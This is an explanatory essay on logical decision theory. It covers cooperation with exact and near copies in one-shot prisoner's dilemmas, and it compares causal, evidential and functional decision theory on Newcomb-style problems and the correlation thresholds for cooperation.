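# Logical decision theory, cooperation between correlated agents, and how correlation should be assigned

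## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories about how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. An agent's decision function is the mathematical function she computes to get from her beliefs, goals and observations to a choice. According to LDT, she should choose as if she were setting the output of that function everywhere it is computed. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, logical decision theorists think a player should cooperate with an exact copy of herself, and sometimes with a player who is merely similar. The usual view is that a rational player should refuse to cooperate.

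### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect before learning the other's choice. In the one-shot version they play once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the following payoffs, with dollars standing for how much a player values each outcome.

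| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | $1,000,000 each | First gets nothing, second gets $1,001,000 |
| First player defects | First gets $1,001,000, second gets nothing | $1,000 each |

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for the second player. Two players who follow the dominance argument therefore get $1,000 each, although both would rather have the $1,000,000 each that mutual cooperation pays. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing her own choice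 alone. Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the game because they saw it as a counterexample to the claim that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

The dominance argument compares the two options while holding the other player's choice fixed. This is a sensible way to reason about a stranger in another room, since neither player's choice can affect the other's. Game theorists therefore treat the two choices as independent. The first player assigns a probability q to the second player's cooperating, and q is the same whether she cooperates or defects. Her expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q if she cooperates and $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 if she defects. Defecting is better by $1,000 for every value of q, so she does not need to estimate q.

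Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the players are psychological twins. Each knows that the other reasons in the same way and from the same considerations, though they still sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. The twins will either both cooperate or both defect, which leaves only the $1,000,000 and $1,000 outcomes as live possibilities and makes cooperation look better. Yet neither twin's act affects the other's, so the dominance argument seems to apply as well as it did before. (Experimenters have also tried the game on real twins. They cooperate more often than strangers do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no suggestion that this argument is what moves them.)

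### Causal and evidential decision theory

The two standard theories of rational choice give different answers in the twin case. Under both, an agent should maximise expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability that it would come about if she acted that way, then adds up the results. The theories differ on how to interpret the "if".

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an act by what she would expect on learning that she had done it. She therefore uses the ordinary conditional probability P(outcome | act). According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should judge an act by what it causes. One common way to make this precise uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* operator, written P(outcome | do(act)). The agent starts from a diagram of what causes what, sets her act to one of the options, and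 recalculates only what that act affects. Anything that merely correlates with her act stays as it was.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that she had picked up the $1 bill, we might guess that she had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 bill in her actual circumstances, she would have been poorer. Causal theorists think that only the second kind of "if" should guide a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a good decision aims at "the good and not just signs of the good".

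An EDT agent facing her twin reasons that if she learned she had cooperated, she would expect her twin to have cooperated too, and so would expect $1,000,000. If she learned she had defected, she would expect $1,000, so she cooperates. A CDT agent reasons that her choice has no causal effect on her twin's. She therefore assigns her twin's cooperation the same probability whichever option she considers, finds that defecting is worth $1,000 more, and defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

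Much depends on what the agent controls. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) considered a programmer who can alter one of two identical programs after the copying but before the game. CDT correctly advises her to make that program defect, because her change does not affect the other copy. A programmer who writes the code that both copies will run determines what both of them do. Soares and Fallenstein argued that she should not write a CDT agent, because the two copies would then defect against each other. The dispute about the twin case is largely about whether a deliberating agent is more like the first programmer or the second.

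### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers first had this argument about a different puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the choice. She put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

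For an EDT agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes one. A CDT agent reasons that the money is either already in box B or not, and that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more either way, so she takes both. She usually finds box B empty, because the predictor has usually foreseen her choice. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

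Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are one. He began by retelling the prisoner's dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000, and if she leaves it, the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. These rules produce exactly the payoffs in the table above. Each prisoner's position then comes down to the following facts:

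1. She can take or leave a thousand dollars.
2. She may also receive a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She receives the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two facts, but its third is that the agent receives the million if and only if someone has predicted that she will leave her thousand.

Lewis closed this gap by removing what he took to be inessential details. He argued that the prediction need not come before the choice, because the early timing only guarantees that the choice cannot affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose result would justify one. The best example is simulation, in which one could build a replica of the agent, place it in a replica of her predicament, and see whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be an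 atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and it does not have to be very accurate. Lewis pointed out that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, so the other prisoner can serve as the replica.

If Lewis is right, anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar prisoner, and anyone who takes both boxes should defect. Lewis endorsed taking both boxes and defecting, however alike the prisoners were and however certain they were of deciding alike. He also thought the equivalence was a reply to people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too bizarre to teach anything, since prisoner's dilemmas are common. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, have argued that the two problems differ significantly. One objection is that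 Lewis neglected differences in what the agents know. This seems a fair objection for ordinary prisoners, who may have little idea how alike they are, but a weaker one for the twin case, in which the players know they are alike by stipulation.

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes this line, arguing that the person facing the boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the choice it expects, however the agent reaches it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. A predictor that paid only people who always pick the alphabetically first option, by contrast, would be rewarding a way of thinking.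 Schwarz is comparing the acts open to a person whose boxes are already filled, while Yudkowsky and Soares are comparing how people with different patterns of choice fare.

### The logical decision theories

An EDT agent cooperates with her twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The usual argument against EDT is the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, since abstaining would not remove a lesion. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Some defenders of EDT say that an agent who has already noticed her urge to smoke learns nothing more by acting on it, so she can smoke.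 Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence also yields a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, distinguished Newcomb's problem from lesion problems by asking whether a CDT agent would want to bind herself to a choice in advance. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her, because this resolution causes the predictor to fill box B. But in a lesion problem she would see no point in binding herself to abstain from smoking, because the resolution would not make her healthier. Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which an agent takes one box and smokes without having to bind herself first.

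LDT is the family of theories that came out of this ambition. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives their common principle as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm", and says that none of the theories is clearly ahead of the others in every respect. Several philosophers had explored similar ideas earlier, including David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Gary Drescher. The theories now called LDT took shape in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky had started that year.

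In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being a program that knows its own source code and has to return some output. Every program that calls it as a subroutine receives that output, and so does every program that calls a logically equivalent subroutine. Dai proposed treating the physical world as one such larger program and picking the output that makes the world run best. People later called this updateless decision theory (UDT), a name the post does not use, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.

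Six days later, Yudkowsky (2009) sketched timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He imagined one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows everything about the two machines but has not done the multiplication is unsure what either will display. If she learns that the Martian one shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venusian one does too, although no signal has passed between them. Yudkowsky proposed adding the unknown result of the calculation to the causal diagram, as if it caused both displays. A decision is also the result of a calculation, and when a TDT agent considers acting differently, she supposes that this result is different, not just her bodily movement. His 2010 paper developed the idea and presented it as a formal version of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality".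 Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, keeps the same basic idea and describes it in terms of a fixed mathematical function.

UDT added the choice of policies, which TDT originally lacked. In its usual form, a UDT agent picks a policy, which is a rule giving an act for every observation she might make, and she picks the one that looks best before she takes any observation into account. Dai's example was a game in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if she would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, and with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs $100. A UDT agent still pays, while CDT and EDT agents refuse, even though before the toss they would have seen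 the value of agreeing to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to have FDT agents choose policies. In a single prisoner's dilemma where neither player observes anything, a policy amounts to one act, so choosing policies instead of acts makes no difference, but it can matter when the players have seen different things.

### Copies and correlation

Two players are copies if they compute the same decision function on the same input, and near-copies if the function or the input differs slightly. For example, two runs of a program are near-copies if their instructions contain different player numbers. A person is also a near-copy of themselves a week earlier if a few of their opinions have changed.

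The correlation C measures how closely the players' choices go together. It is the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, minus the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. C is 1 − 0 = 1 against an exact copy and 0 against a stranger whose choice is independent of the agent's. In Newcomb's problem, filling box B counts as the predictor cooperating, so C = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

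Decision theories disagree about how to read the "if" in this definition. An EDT agent reads it as "on learning that", so her C is high whenever her own choice would be good evidence about the other player's. A CDT agent reads it causally and sets C to 0 for any two players who cannot affect each other, even twins. An LDT agent asks what the other player would do if her own decision function returned a different output. If he computes the same function, his output would change with hers. If he is a near-copy, or a stranger who thinks similarly, she needs a way to decide how much his choice would change with hers. This leaves open when LDT recommends cooperation and where the correlation it relies on comes from.

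## How the theory derives cooperation with an exact copy

An FDT agent supposes in turn that her decision function returns each of the acts open to her, and works out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares express this in the fourth equation of their paper, which in slightly simplified notation is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(F = a))

The left-hand side is the decision function, which takes three inputs and returns an act. The symbols have the following meanings:

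- P is the agent's probability distribution, which contains her beliefs. It covers ordinary facts, such as whether a box is full, and also the results of calculations. Someone who has not yet added 6,288 and 1,048 can have a variable for the sum, with most of its probability on 7,336.
- G is a graph, a diagram of arrows showing which variables would change if another one did. In a CDT agent's graph every arrow stands for a cause. An FDT agent's graph also has arrows from the result of a calculation to whatever depends on that result. Yudkowsky and Soares take G as given, since nobody has a general method for drawing it.
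- x is what the agent has observed.
- V is the value of the outcome to the agent, and E is its expected value.
- F stands for the output of the agent's own decision function on the inputs P, G and x. (Yudkowsky and Soares write it as FDT(P, G, x) with the three inputs underlined.)
- *do* is Pearl's operator, as in CDT, but the agent applies it to F and so recalculates whatever the arrows out of F lead to.

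The equation for CDT has the agent's physical act in place of F. A CDT agent also revises her probabilities when she observes x, whereas an FDT agent uses x to pick which variable to set, which is the output of her function on x. This difference in how they use x doesn't matter in the twin case, because neither player observes anything during the game. If everything that correlates with an agent's act is an effect of that act, EDT, CDT and FDT agents all choose alike.

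### A variable for one's own output

The agent uses F in the calculation that determines F. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she can do this without already knowing her choice, because she needs only a name for the output, not its value. A student can likewise write "let n be the answer" before working anything out. When the agent sets F to "cooperate" and then to "defect", she is supposing each output, not forming beliefs about what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these suppositions to notes on scratch paper.

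P and G have to include a variable that refers to P and G themselves. If the agent's model had to contain a full copy of itself, that copy would need another copy inside it, and so on without end. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how a program can avoid this regress and still work with an accurate description of itself. The technique is called quining, and its simplest use is a program that prints its own text. Such a program contains a quoted template and an instruction to print the template twice, once without quotation marks and once with them. An agent's model can refer to itself in a similar way, by including short instructions for reconstructing the whole model.

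The agent may be fairly sure of F's value before she finishes computing it. If she understands the twin case, she will expect both herself and her twin to cooperate. This doesn't tempt her to defect and collect $1,001,000, because whenever she considers defecting, she considers a situation in which her twin defects too. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same temptation in Newcomb's problem, for an agent who is confident that she will take one box and that box B is therefore full. She isn't moved by it, because to consider taking both boxes she has to suppose that her function returns a different output, which changes the prediction too.

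### The calculation for twins

An FDT agent's graph for the twin case needs four variables: F, her own act, her twin's act and her payoff V. The players compute the same function on the same inputs, so one arrow leads from F to her act and another leads from F to her twin's act. Arrows from both acts lead to V. She then proceeds as follows:

1. She sets F to "cooperate". Both arrows out of F carry the change, so both players cooperate and she gets $1,000,000.
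2. She starts again and sets F to "defect". Both players now defect, and she gets $1,000.
3. The first figure is higher, so her function returns "cooperate".

Her twin goes through the same steps and also cooperates, so the two outcomes in which the players choose differently never occur. She has counted only her own money, and her calculation doesn't involve trust, signals or promises.

A CDT agent draws a different graph, with no arrow from the variable she sets to her twin's act. She knows that she and her twin will probably act alike, and explains this by their shared make-up, a common cause with an arrow to each player's act. She sets her own act, and the *do* operator cuts the arrow into it, so the new setting gives her no information about the shared make-up. The only arrow out of her act leads to V. Her twin's probability of cooperating therefore stays at q, and defecting comes out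 $1,000 ahead.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace this difference to an ambiguity about what it means to change a policy. They consider two agents with identical source code, which a computer compiles into a policy for each of them. On a physical reading, changing one agent's policy means changing the result of compiling her copy of the code, which leaves the other agent's policy as it was. On a logical reading, it means changing what the code compiles to everywhere, which changes both policies. CDT agents use the physical reading and FDT agents the logical one. MacDermott and colleagues add that a CDT agent who chooses a policy instead of an act still defects, because on the physical reading her twin's policy does not depend on hers.

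### Why this is not evidential decision theory

An EDT agent facing her twin arrives at the same two figures, $1,000,000 and $1,000, by treating her own act as evidence about her twin's. She would treat any other correlation the same way. An FDT agent counts a correlation only if it runs through the output of her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. In their account, two systems' behaviour depends subjunctively on a function if both compute it, and the idea extends to a predictor who models the agent's function. Suppose two pink calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, are working out the same sum. Their displays both depend on that sum, but their colours match by coincidence, so if the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

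EDT and FDT agents act differently in the smoking lesion problem. An EDT agent can reuse her model of Newcomb's problem by renaming its parts, so that a disposition to take both boxes becomes the lesion and a full box becomes survival. She then values abstaining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she abstains. An FDT agent can't reuse her model, because it has an arrow from F to the prediction, which represents the predictor reasoning about her function. A lesion doesn't reason about anything, so no arrow leads from F to cancer.

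To analyze the case, Yudkowsky and Soares had to specify how the lesion makes people love smoking. They supposed that smoking is worth $1,000 to someone with the lesion and −$1 to someone without it. These two kinds of people have different values and so compute different functions, and the agent cannot tell which kind she is. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion. Setting the output of the smoking-lover's function to "smoke" does not change p. It gains her $1,000 if she has the lesion and makes no difference otherwise, so smoking is better by $1,000 × p. She therefore smokes, ignoring a correlation that an EDT agent would take into account.

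In this odd story, an agent has to choose without knowing what she wants. The philosopher Ellery Eells complained that it was contrived, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They also point out that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation the EDT agent relies on would not exist. They recommend that philosophers drop the example.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a different case, XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes a letter asking her for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay on receiving it, or the house has termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent who receives it pays, because paying would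 be excellent evidence that she has no termites. Knowing her own mind perfectly would not change her choice, as it would in the lesion problem.

An FDT agent refuses to pay. Her output affects whether she pays and whether the letter comes, but not whether she has termites. If t is the probability of termites, a policy of paying costs her an average of $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t), while a policy of refusing costs an average of $1,000,000 × t. Soares and Levinstein expected that some readers would still feel tempted to pay, so the verdict is open to dispute. But the case shows that an FDT agent doesn't cooperate with her twin just because cooperating would be good news.

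EDT and FDT also differ in how they treat an agent's beliefs about her own choice. The EDT equation that Yudkowsky and Soares use excludes any act with probability zero, so an EDT agent who was certain that she would defect against her twin could not evaluate cooperating, and she would defect. An FDT agent overrides her expectation when she sets F, so her starting beliefs about her own choice don't matter. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that many philosophers think probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero can be meaningful, in which case EDT needn't have this flaw.

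Yudkowsky and Soares reply to defences of this kind with a case that leaves a little uncertainty. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check-up. An EDT agent who nearly always takes the $1 will regard taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. An FDT agent takes the $100, because the output of her function has no effect on cosmic rays.

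### When the same agent defects

An FDT agent cooperates only because of the arrow from F to the other player's act. If the other player defects unconditionally, setting F to "cooperate" gets her nothing and setting it to "defect" gets her $1,000, so she defects. She also defects against a CDT agent, even if she understands that agent perfectly, because the dominance argument leads a CDT agent to defect whatever her function returns. Against someone who cooperates unconditionally, she defects and gets $1,001,000.

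In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (posting as So8res) calls it a common confusion to think that LDT agents are "genial and friendly" towards each other. To cooperate, an LDT agent needs the other player to have a matching decision procedure, but the rest of their minds can differ. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, a set of comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares gives the example of two people who recognise a simple game, run the same short calculation and make the same move. The same two people would fail to draw identical pictures, because a drawing depends on many personal details that the calculation leaves out.

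### The objection that the other choice is already fixed

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that many people in the rationality community, the circle around forums such as LessWrong, take FDT very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not. Causal theorists answer the derivation with the dominance argument, which treats the twin's choice as fixed whatever the agent does. Joyce (2016), in *Causal Decision Theory*, calls this a standard argument about the prisoner's dilemma and applies it to a player and her twin.

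Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance depends on what one holds fixed. The causal theorist changes the agent's act and holds her twin's act fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336. If one instead holds fixed the fact that the twins choose alike, switching from cooperating to defecting costs $999,000. One can also define dominance in terms of conditional probabilities, and then abstaining "dominates" in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance is not a neutral test, because every expected utility theory has its own version of it. This seems right, although it removes an argument for CDT without supplying one for FDT.

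Soares therefore denies that an LDT agent passes up a guaranteed $1,000. On this view, "I defect while my twin cooperates" describes something that can't happen, so the two sides disagree about which outcomes belong in the table. An evidential theorist need not deny that she passes up the money. In *Riches and Rationality*, a character called Erica, who has taken one box in Newcomb's problem, agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both, but still thinks she chose correctly. An LDT agent in her position would not agree that taking both boxes would have made her richer.

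Schwarz thinks this gets ordinary conditionals wrong. If box B is in fact empty, the natural thing to say in English is that you would get an empty box if you took only that one. Schwarz advises defenders of FDT to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to speak only about what would happen if FDT gave a different output. He also rejects the charge that CDT agents imagine impossible things. When a causal theorist considers what would happen if you took one box, she can suppose that your decision function returns "one box" too.

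This last reply works better for a fallible predictor than for an exact copy. If the agent's function had returned "cooperate", her twin's would have too, since it is the same function on the same inputs. To keep the twin defecting, the causal theorist has to imagine a change in only one player, such as a small physical disturbance in one brain. That is coherent, but the players are then no longer copies. The logical supposition has problems too, because a function that returns "cooperate" does so necessarily.

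Carlsmith's version of the twin case is probably the most persuasive against CDT. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, moves the copy far away, and gives both systems the same inputs: a simulated room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. They are too far apart for light to travel between them before both have chosen. Yet whatever the agent writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the copy's. Even if someone offered it $10 million to make the two boards differ, it would fail.

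Now suppose the agent follows CDT and starts out 99% sure that its copy will defect. It values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000, so it defects. But it also knows that its copy will do whatever it does, so it should expect $1,000,000 if it cooperates, not the $10,000 it used to make its choice. Carlsmith thinks defecting here is crazy. The case has advantages over Newcomb's problem because it involves no predictor handing out prizes, and the argument for cooperating is just as good after the copying as before it.

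The case doesn't favour LDT over EDT, as both kinds of agent cooperate. It is also less compelling when the copy is inexact. Carlsmith thinks the choices could stay strongly correlated if one player had a blue hat and the other a red one, or if the copying introduced small errors. But the sense of controlling the other player weakens, because two slightly different minds would soon diverge if they started acting on whims. Soares sees nothing mysterious to explain, because he takes "you" to refer to every place where an exact copy of you is running. Carlsmith replied that it would still feel like controlling something else.

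### The objection that the case rewards irrationality

Schwarz objects that cooperating can be irrational even if cooperators do better against their twins. In his example, a prisoner called Twinky and her clone can each cooperate by staying silent or defect by confessing. He grants that prisoners who stay silent fare better, given that their clones do the same, but he still thinks Twinky should confess. On this view, the case shows only that being a cooperator is advantageous.

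Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce had already defended taking both boxes in a similar way. On their account, he argued that abstaining from smoking in the lesion problem is clearly irrational, and that taking one box is irrational by analogy. He added that we shouldn't think less of an agent whose situation happens to punish rational dispositions. Lewis wrote in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward.

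Causal theorists can also explain why cooperating looks attractive without calling it rational. Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that an agent should commit herself to taking one box if she can do so before the prediction. But an agent who has bound herself makes no decision later, since she is only carrying out a plan. Changing what the agent wants can also produce cooperation. If a player valued her twin's money as much as her own, cooperating would give a combined $2,000,000 instead of $1,001,000 if the twin cooperated, and $1,001,000 instead of $2,000 if the twin defected, so CDT would recommend it. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have taken this route. This is a plausible explanation of why people cooperate, but it does little to settle what a selfish player should do against her copy.

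The LDT reply about Newcomb's predictor also applies to twins, since twins whose shared reasoning ended in cooperation would have received $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT fails by its own standard, because a CDT agent who expects to face such problems would, if she could, modify herself to stop following CDT in them. Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not call a theory rational if it implies that people should abandon it.

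However, appeals to who ends up rich can also support conclusions that no decision theory endorses. Schwarz gives the example of arguing that you should fly first class because first-class passengers are richer than economy passengers. An LDT agent would reply that her wealth doesn't depend on her choice of seat, whereas her twin's act does depend on her function's output. That is a good answer, but it relies on the claim about dependence, not on the statistics. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) similarly thinks that the winnings of EDT agents in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise to other problems.

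Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning roughly one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The original would always lose this game, while a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to the FDT agent, but the punishment seems to depend only on how people act. Schwarz thinks any notion of fairness on which FDT always wins will turn out to be tailored to FDT.

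Schwarz would rather compare agents who face the same problem, regardless of how they came to face it. He concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, and says he can't prove from neutral premises that his own test is the right one.

Lewis had reached a similar impasse with the one-boxers. He wanted to show that everyone must agree that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. So he imagined a predictor who promises a million to anyone predicted to choose irrationally by the one-boxers' own standard. But if the subject believes the promise, choosing that way becomes very good news, which makes it rational by that standard, so the story contradicts itself. Lewis concluded that the debate was "a standoff", because two-boxers can consistently say that the predictor is rewarding irrationality and one-boxers can consistently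 deny it.

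## How strong the correlation must be for cooperation to pay

An exact copy of an agent always makes the same choice as she does, but most players she could meet would match her less reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares think an imperfect model of an agent, or some randomness in her choice, weakens subjunctive dependence without removing it. An LDT agent may therefore have some reason to cooperate with a player who is only roughly like her. Suppose for now that she knows how strongly their choices are correlated. Whether she should cooperate then depends on the payoffs.

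### Games in which cooperating always costs the same

A player who cooperates in the twin case gives up $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000, whatever the other player does. Call the cost c and the benefit b. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability u if she cooperates and with probability v if she defects, so that C = u − v. Compared with what she would get from mutual defection, she expects to gain b × u − c by cooperating and b × v by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when b × (u − v) is greater than c, or:

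C > c/b

With the twin payoffs, c/b is 0.001. Suppose the other player would cooperate with probability 0.302 if the agent cooperated and 0.3 if the agent defected. The agent then expects $302,000 from cooperating and $301,000 from defecting, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the other player's probability of cooperating is enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

The threshold can also be stated in terms of the probability p that the other player makes the same choice as the agent. If p is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects, then u = p and v = 1 − p, so C = 2p − 1. Cooperation pays when p is above (1 + c/b)/2, which is 0.5005 for the twin payoffs. Lewis found this figure in 1979. He averaged the probabilities of a match if the agent cooperates and if she defects, so his version also covers cases in which the two differ. He added that the threshold would be somewhat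 higher for someone who values each extra dollar less as she gets richer, because $1,000 would then be worth more than a thousandth of $1,000,000. Causal and evidential theorists disagree only above the threshold, since both think that the player should defect below it.

The threshold is so low because the benefit is a thousand times the cost. Suppose instead that people from two distant civilisations play once. A player who cooperates has a 1% chance of dying, and a player who defects gives the other a 2% chance of dying. Now c/b is 0.5, so C must be above 0.5, or the match probability above 0.75. Two strangers would have to think very much alike to reach that. As the cost approaches the benefit, the threshold approaches 1, a correlation that only an exact copy would reach.

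Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives an example with the same threshold. Each player gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. A player who cooperates therefore gives up 3 points and adds 6 to the other player's score. Topper supposes that the two agents' decisions are "80% correlated", meaning that if an FDT agent cooperates, the other player also cooperates with probability 0.8. The FDT agent then expects 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 points from cooperating. If the other player is just as likely to match a defection, the agent expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 points from defecting, so it cooperates.

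Topper's 80% is a match probability, which corresponds to a C of only 0.6. The distinction would matter if the figure were 70%, because a C of 0.7 would be enough for cooperation to pay, but a match probability of 0.7 gives a C of 0.4, which is too low.

EDT and LDT agents can both use these formulas, although they may disagree about the value of C for a given pair of players. For a CDT agent, C is always 0 in these games, so it never reaches the threshold.

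### When a single similarity number is ambiguous

In many prisoner's dilemmas, how much a player loses by cooperating depends on what the other player does. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player then gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so there is no longer a single value of c to put into the formula.

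Suppose someone tells the agent how similar the other player is to her, as a number between 0 and 1. The number could be the match probability p. It could also be the probability s that the other player's choice mirrors hers, where he otherwise chooses independently of her. If it is s, she also needs to know his fallback, which is what he does when he isn't mirroring her. The table compares three possible meanings of the number.

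| Meaning of the number | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| He matches her choice with probability p | 3p | 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p | p > 5/7 |
| He mirrors her with probability s and otherwise defects | 3s | 1 | s > 1/3 |
| He mirrors her with probability s and otherwise cooperates | 3 | s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s | s > 1/2 |

A similarity of 0.6 is therefore too low if it is a match probability, but high enough if it is a probability of mirroring. At 0.4, she should cooperate if his fallback is to defect, and defect if his fallback is to cooperate.

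The thresholds still differ when they are all converted to C. A player who mirrors the agent with probability s has a C of s whatever he does otherwise, so the last two thresholds are already values of C. A match probability of 5/7 corresponds to a C of 3/7, which is also the threshold when the other player mirrors her with probability s and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The agent thus needs a C above 1/3, 3/7 or 1/2, depending on how the other player behaves when he isn't mirroring her.

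The fallback matters because it determines what she loses by cooperating with someone who isn't mirroring her. If he mirrors her, cooperating gains her 2 points, because she gets 3 instead of 1. If he doesn't, cooperating loses her 1 point when he defects and 2 points when he cooperates. She should therefore cooperate if 2s is greater than 1 − s when his fallback is to defect, or greater than 2(1 − s) when it is to cooperate. With the twin payoffs, she loses $1,000 under either fallback, so the threshold is 0.001 for both.

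Biologists call this property of the twin payoffs "equal gains from switching". *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen 2018) uses two prisoner's dilemmas that lack it. In the first, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 3.1 and a lone cooperator 0.1. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 against a cooperator but by 1.9 against a defector. For cooperation to be the better choice, the mirroring probability s must be above about 0.66 if the other player's fallback is to defect, but only above about 0.09 if it is to cooperate. In the second game, a lone defector gets 4.9 and a lone cooperator 1.9, and the two thresholds are swapped. So an agent who knows s exactly may still not know whether to cooperate if it doesn't know the other player's fallback.

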